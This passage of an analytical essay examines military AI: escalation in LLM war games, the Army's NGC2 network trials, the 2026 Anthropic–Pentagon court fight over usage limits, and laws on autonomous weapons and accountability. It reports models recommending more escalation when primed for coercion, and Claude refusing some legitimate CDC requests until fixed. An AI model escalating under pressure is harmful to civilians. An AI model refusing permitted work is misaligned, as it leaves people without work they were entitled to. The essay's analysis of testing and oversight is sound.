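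The results also depend heavily on wording. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight newer models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and raises the question of whether another language might encourage restraint. A war game can therefore show that a model is capable of recommending escalation, but it can't reliably show how often the model would do so in a headquarters.

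The deadline result still suggests a useful test. An army could give its planning software the same problem twice, once with "we must decide by 18:00" and once without, and compare the plans. If the deadline alone makes the plans more violent, officers need to know that before a war, because most wartime requests will have deadlines.

### What the NGC2 trials tested

The Army tested its NGC2 network in four sets of trials.

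| Trial | Date | Unit | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting, five events | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 4th Infantry Division | Adding functions step by step |
| Ivy Mass | April to May 2026 | 4th Infantry Division | A whole division in Colorado, under emulated jamming and cyber attack |
| Lightning Surge | Through 2026 | 25th Infantry Division | A second prototype on older hardware; the third event linked Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines |
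| Project Convergence Capstone 6 | July 2026 | 4th Infantry Division | About 10,000 soldiers in the desert, against a live opposing force |

The Army's evaluation early in 2026 left the main DDIL tests to later events, but Ivy Sting provided some evidence that a unit can work alone. When simulated jamming cut Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott's cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud, the squadron kept tracking the battle and carrying out its tasks, then exchanged the missing data when the link returned (DVIDS's *4ID Forges the Future of War*). Designers intend graceful degradation to work this way. Scott called the exchange seamless, but exchanging data is harder when both sides have made conflicting changes to the same record, and he didn't say whether the squadron and the division had done so.

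Conditions were harsher at Ivy Mass, where engineers fitted small devices into the cables of vehicles' communications equipment. The devices imitated jamming of low-orbit satellites and mobile-phone networks without transmitting anything that could disrupt civilians. Soldiers first had to work out whether they were dealing with a broken cable, a failed radio or an attack, and then switch to a backup. Reports of units overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds, according to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026).

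This is an advance in how the Army trains, but the number of successes means little without the number of attempts. Overcoming 300 disruptions would be a 75% success rate if units faced 400, but only 10% if they faced 3,000. Feeney gives no total and describes the device as imitating only satellite and mobile-phone jamming, which leaves open how the other radios would perform under jamming.

Capstone 6 was the largest test. Soldiers found the live map of friendly units and some of the AI applications useful. They also said that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications lacked data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Hills, interference and competition for radio frequencies cut links to drones, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił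 problemy*. Terrain and weather caused some of these problems, and an enemy could cause more.

The simulation team for Capstone 6 generated messages from imaginary units to load the network with realistic traffic. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, told Borgeson that the Army was still developing ways to simulate complex DDIL conditions and hoped to have a better model by the next experiment. The later trials went well beyond the early-2026 evaluation, but they didn't show how the data layer and cloud perform under the full combination of jamming, cyber attack and lost equipment.

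The Army nevertheless began sending parts of NGC2 to more units. III Armored Corps is receiving the transport and infrastructure layers first, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). Those hardware layers include the kind of equipment that had trouble in the heat. Officials said they might drop poor hardware but did not name any.

Later units will also have less time to learn the system than the test divisions had, as Joe Welch, the official in charge of the Army's command systems, acknowledged in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026). The 4th Infantry Division spent most of a year with the suppliers' engineers, so its results may overstate what a newly equipped unit can do.

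### Updates and the people who check

A test result applies to the version tested. The 25th Infantry Division held its third Lightning Surge in May 2026, a month before the Army chose the common data layer. Much of what the division learned about tactics will still be useful, but the exercise provides little evidence about the new layer's reliability.

Small updates have the same effect more slowly. If a system receives one update a week, and each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one serious fault within six months is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁶). The Army can't repeat a ten-day exercise with 10,000 soldiers every week, but it can record the data from one exercise and replay it through each new version overnight, comparing the tracks, labels and recommendations with those from the previous version. A replay can't show how soldiers would react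 to a change, so larger changes still need to be tested with soldiers in the field.

Someone independent also has to judge the results. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which evaluated NGC2, is part of the Army, which is buying the system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the command. Congress created that office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests and report to both lawmakers and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

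An independent check is meant to duplicate some work. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so with the same workload each person would cover more than four instead of about two. Staff would have less time to question a test plan before an exercise, when a missing condition can still be added. The harm is harder to measure than the saving, because a fault that nobody looked for leaves no record until it causes an accident. The saving is small compared with the nearly $4 billion the Army requested for NGC2 alone for the next fiscal year.

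### What an adequate test would measure

Testers should follow a report through the whole system, from the sensor to the order and the assessment afterwards. They should place known targets and civilian objects on a test range, then count how many targets the unit struck correctly, how many it missed and how many civilian objects it approved for attack. They should repeat the test with the old equipment, or with the AI switched off, because otherwise they can't tell what the new system contributed.

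Testers need many more runs than a demonstration provides. A chain that works only 74 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of three perfect runs in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chain works at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent runs without a failure. To show that it works at least 99 per cent of the time, they need 299. Even if all 26 live howitzer missions that Anduril publicised had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 11 per cent at the same confidence level. Most of the runs can be simulated, with enough live ones to check that the simulation is realistic.

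When testers report speed, they should publish and explain the slowest cases as well as the average. If nine fire missions take 30 seconds each and the tenth takes 20 minutes, the median is 30 seconds, but the soldiers waiting for the tenth may be dead by then.

Testers should also cause failures on purpose. NGC2's 40 or so applications form about 780 possible pairs, and testing one pair a day would take more than two years, so it would be better to start with shared causes of failure. Testers could remove the cloud, then the main data source, the image model and the identity service, and send a faulty update to a few tablets. For each failure, they would record how long users took to notice, which jobs stopped, what share of disruptions the unit overcame, and how long the records took to agree again. They could also plant one false track and count how many headquarters copied it and how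 many still displayed it an hour after someone corrected the original.

The soldiers should be ordinary users without the supplier's engineers beside them, and the opposing force should be free to jam, deceive and attack when it likes. These conditions would make the exercise more expensive and its results more embarrassing, which is a reason to set the pass marks beforehand. Officials declared Capstone 6 a success on the day it ended, when its more than 100 assessors were very unlikely to have finished analysing what they had recorded.

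## Who can set limits: suppliers, governments and law

An officer who reviews a target can refuse that one strike, but can't choose which AI model the software uses, what its supplier agreed to, or which rules apply. Suppliers, governments and the law set those limits. In 2026 an American company and the Pentagon went to court over who ultimately sets them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,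 lists these facts as undisputed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now refusing a department-wide policy.

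Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also argued that restricting surveillance to lawful uses was too weak a limit, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was more about who could forbid these uses than about whether the Pentagon planned them.

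On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Claude was still running in Maven when American forces attacked Iran the next day.

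Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI had already done so for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published part of OpenAI's agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars its software from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says this refers to the rules in force when it signed. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

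### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the designation under that law and the wider bans in March, and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also pointed to an email that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

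The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this law. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

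The technical danger looks smaller than the Pentagon first claimed. Neither side disputed before Judge Lin that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so the majority relied on the company's control over training and future versions.

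A model might still refuse a task in battle that nobody thought to test. Something similar happened outside the military in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The Pentagon could test every supplier's model by giving it several hundred realistic military tasks and counting the refusals.

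The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

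### What a supplier may refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is that a company should not govern military operations. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If Michael is right, this arrangement was a bad idea, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's decision, and the person making it would not be elected.

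A developer can also fairly refuse uses it thinks unsafe, because it knows how its model fails. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials supported Anthropic. They warned that companies can't keep their promises to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

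These two positions are compatible if the supplier states its limits before the sale and stays out of individual operations afterwards. A crane manufacturer states a maximum load but doesn't approve each lift. The buyer can accept the limit or choose another product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. On these facts, the Pentagon had good reason to end the contract if it couldn't accept the terms, but much weaker reason to treat the company as a saboteur.

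The two disputed limits, on weapons and on surveillance, also need to be settled differently. Realistic tests could show whether a model is reliable enough to direct a weapon, though the result may change with the next version. Congress should decide how much surveillance Americans should accept, because testing can't settle that. A contract is a weak substitute for testing or legislation, since Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or tell whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms.

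### When one supplier goes

A Pentagon official complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning that it had no replacement ready if one company's model became unavailable. He was right, even apart from any quarrel over ethics, because a supplier can also go bankrupt, have a security breach, or release a model with a serious fault.

A language model is harder to replace than a radio because another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions, and tests of the old model show little about the new one. If 20 tools in a headquarters relied on one model, and a team needed five working days to adapt and retest each tool, the work would take 20 weeks, or 140 of the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. A headquarters should therefore keep a second model installed and test both every month on the same saved problems. This adds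 to the cost of testing, and it helps only if the two models don't share a cloud region or an identity service.

Adding suppliers makes the system more dependable but doesn't restore the limits Anthropic wanted. If every supplier accepts any lawful use, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

### Allies on American software

European governments have a similar worry about the United States itself. In March 2025 the US government stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American government service. NATO bought its version of Maven the same month. European forces also rely on Starlink or other American satellites for some of their communications, and the European Union doesn't expect its own network, IRIS², to be fully in service before about 2030.

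Governments usually propose three remedies, and each deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open interfaces | Another company can replace one part without rebuilding the rest | Somebody still has to build and test the replacement |
| Government-owned data | A country can take its records to a new supplier | The models, and the software that links the records, may stay with the old one |
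| National hosting | The servers stand on home soil, and staff can disconnect them from abroad | The supplier still controls updates, licences and repairs |

Storing data within a country's borders does not guarantee its secrecy if an American company hosts it. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. A country can encrypt stored files with its own keys, but software normally has to decrypt them before it can search or combine them.

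A disconnected copy of the software is safer from a foreign order and would keep working if the supplier withdrew. But without updates, it would soon contain known flaws and models that had not been trained on the enemy's newest equipment. Europeans could reasonably accept these weaknesses for a few months while they changed supplier. They would need the technical documents, some trained staff and the right to keep running the last version, all of which are much easier to obtain before signing a contract than during a crisis.

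### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. OpenAI's 2026 agreement still cites the 2023 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

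This wording doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review and approve many such weapons before development and again before units receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences against sudden missile attacks on ships and bases. The deputy defence secretary can also waive it if there is an urgent military need.

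Decision-support systems such as Maven largely fall outside the definition. Maven proposes a target and a person orders the strike, so the software doesn't engage anything by itself, even if the person looks at the target for only 20 seconds. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen, and the missile has to pass its tests. But the directive does not require the same senior review for the software that put the target on the list.

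A better rule would be based on how much a human reviewer can check. The Pentagon could require senior approval for any software that proposes targets faster than reviewers can examine the evidence, whatever its place in the kill chain. It seems to be loosening its rules instead. In its January 2026 strategy, it promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI, and created a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute, which would include much of Directive 3000.09.

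Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on autonomous weapons through 2029. The 2025 act also states that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. None of these provisions sets a minimum standard for reviewing the targets that software proposes in a conventional war.

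### Distinction, precaution and legal review

If contracts allow any lawful use, the limits depend largely on the law of war. Its duty of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives. The duty of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Both duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that both bind its forces. Under the protocol, attackers who doubt whether a building such as a school is civilian must presume that it is.

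AI affects which checks on targets are "feasible". A staff with 1,000 targets and no software might plausibly say it had no time to compare each one with a current public map. If a program can make those comparisons in minutes, the excuse is much weaker. Armed forces that use AI to find targets faster should therefore expect investigators to ask why they didn't also use it to check those targets.

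The protocol also requires its members to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and decide whether its use would be illegal. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Governments disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare, though the case is stronger for a tool that determines which buildings people attack than for one that plans fuel deliveries. Engineers may also replace a version of the software a month after lawyers review it. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the legal review when an update changes which targets the software can propose or what information reviewers see.

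### The search for international rules

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area and duration of use, and require that a person be able to intervene. It also argues that decision-support software should aid human legal judgement but not replace it.

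Most governments favour a new agreement on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. Detailed negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block a binding text. Their draft concerns weapons that select and engage targets, so it too leaves out most of what Maven does.

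The United States argues that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary commitments. India has called a binding treaty premature. Opponents of a treaty also fear that a broad definition would cover useful missile defences, and that rivals would sign and then cheat. Cheating is a serious concern because a software update could let a weapon attack without waiting for approval, and an inspector could not see the change from outside. The risk of cheating is a weaker argument against rules on testing and record-keeping, which protect an army from its own mistakes even if its enemy ignores them.

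Texts that cover military AI more broadly, including decision support, are voluntary. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced more detailed commitments. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a text on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the 2024 summit's text. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

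### Tracing responsibility

Suppose a strike destroys a clinic because the data owner left an old entry in the database, the software firm's display didn't show the entry's age, an analyst approved the target in a minute, and the commander had demanded 1,000 targets that day. Each of the four can truthfully say that the mistake would not have happened without the others.

A country is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever person or program failed. To convict an individual of a crime, prosecutors usually have to show intent or knowledge, which is hard when everyone trusted the same wrong record. Commanders can also be liable if they did nothing when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes, but an honest mistake may not be a crime.

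Lawsuits against suppliers face high barriers in the United States. In 1992 an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and the companies behind the Aegis system on the ship that shot the plane down. The United States paid the families $61.8 million in 1996 without admitting legal liability, which shows that families can be compensated without anyone establishing who made which mistake.

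Investigators need particular records to do that:

| Contributor | What investigators would ask | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Who last checked the entry, and did anyone object? | Every version of the entry, with dates, sources and comments |
| Software firm | What did the software recommend, and what did it hide? | Model version, settings, prompts, outputs and test results |
| Analyst | What could the analyst see, and for how long? | The screen as displayed, time spent, and the reason for approving or refusing |
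| Commander | Who set the pace and accepted the risk? | Orders, staffing, legal advice and warnings from subordinates |

These records need so little storage that space is no reason not to keep them. Five minutes of video at two megabits a second takes 75 megabytes, so a clip for each of the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in Iran would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Tampering is a greater risk. To make later changes visible, the software can add a digital fingerprint of the previous log entry to each new one, and an office outside the command can hold a second copy.

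The supplier can't do this job for the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but that Anthropic has no access to the scores. Investigators would have to get them from the Pentagon, the organisation they are investigating. They therefore need the legal power to demand records from the military and its contractors, and a deadline for publishing whatever secrecy allows. The general who led the Minab inquiry had no power to publish his findings.

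Investigators would also need the software itself. Those who examined the Vincennes case could replay the ship's data tapes. To rerun a language model, investigators need the exact version, its instructions and the data it received. They also need a log of its original answer, because the same model can answer differently the second time. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Unless somebody kept a copy of the version that Maven was using on 28 February, nobody can run it again to check what part it played in choosing that day's targets.
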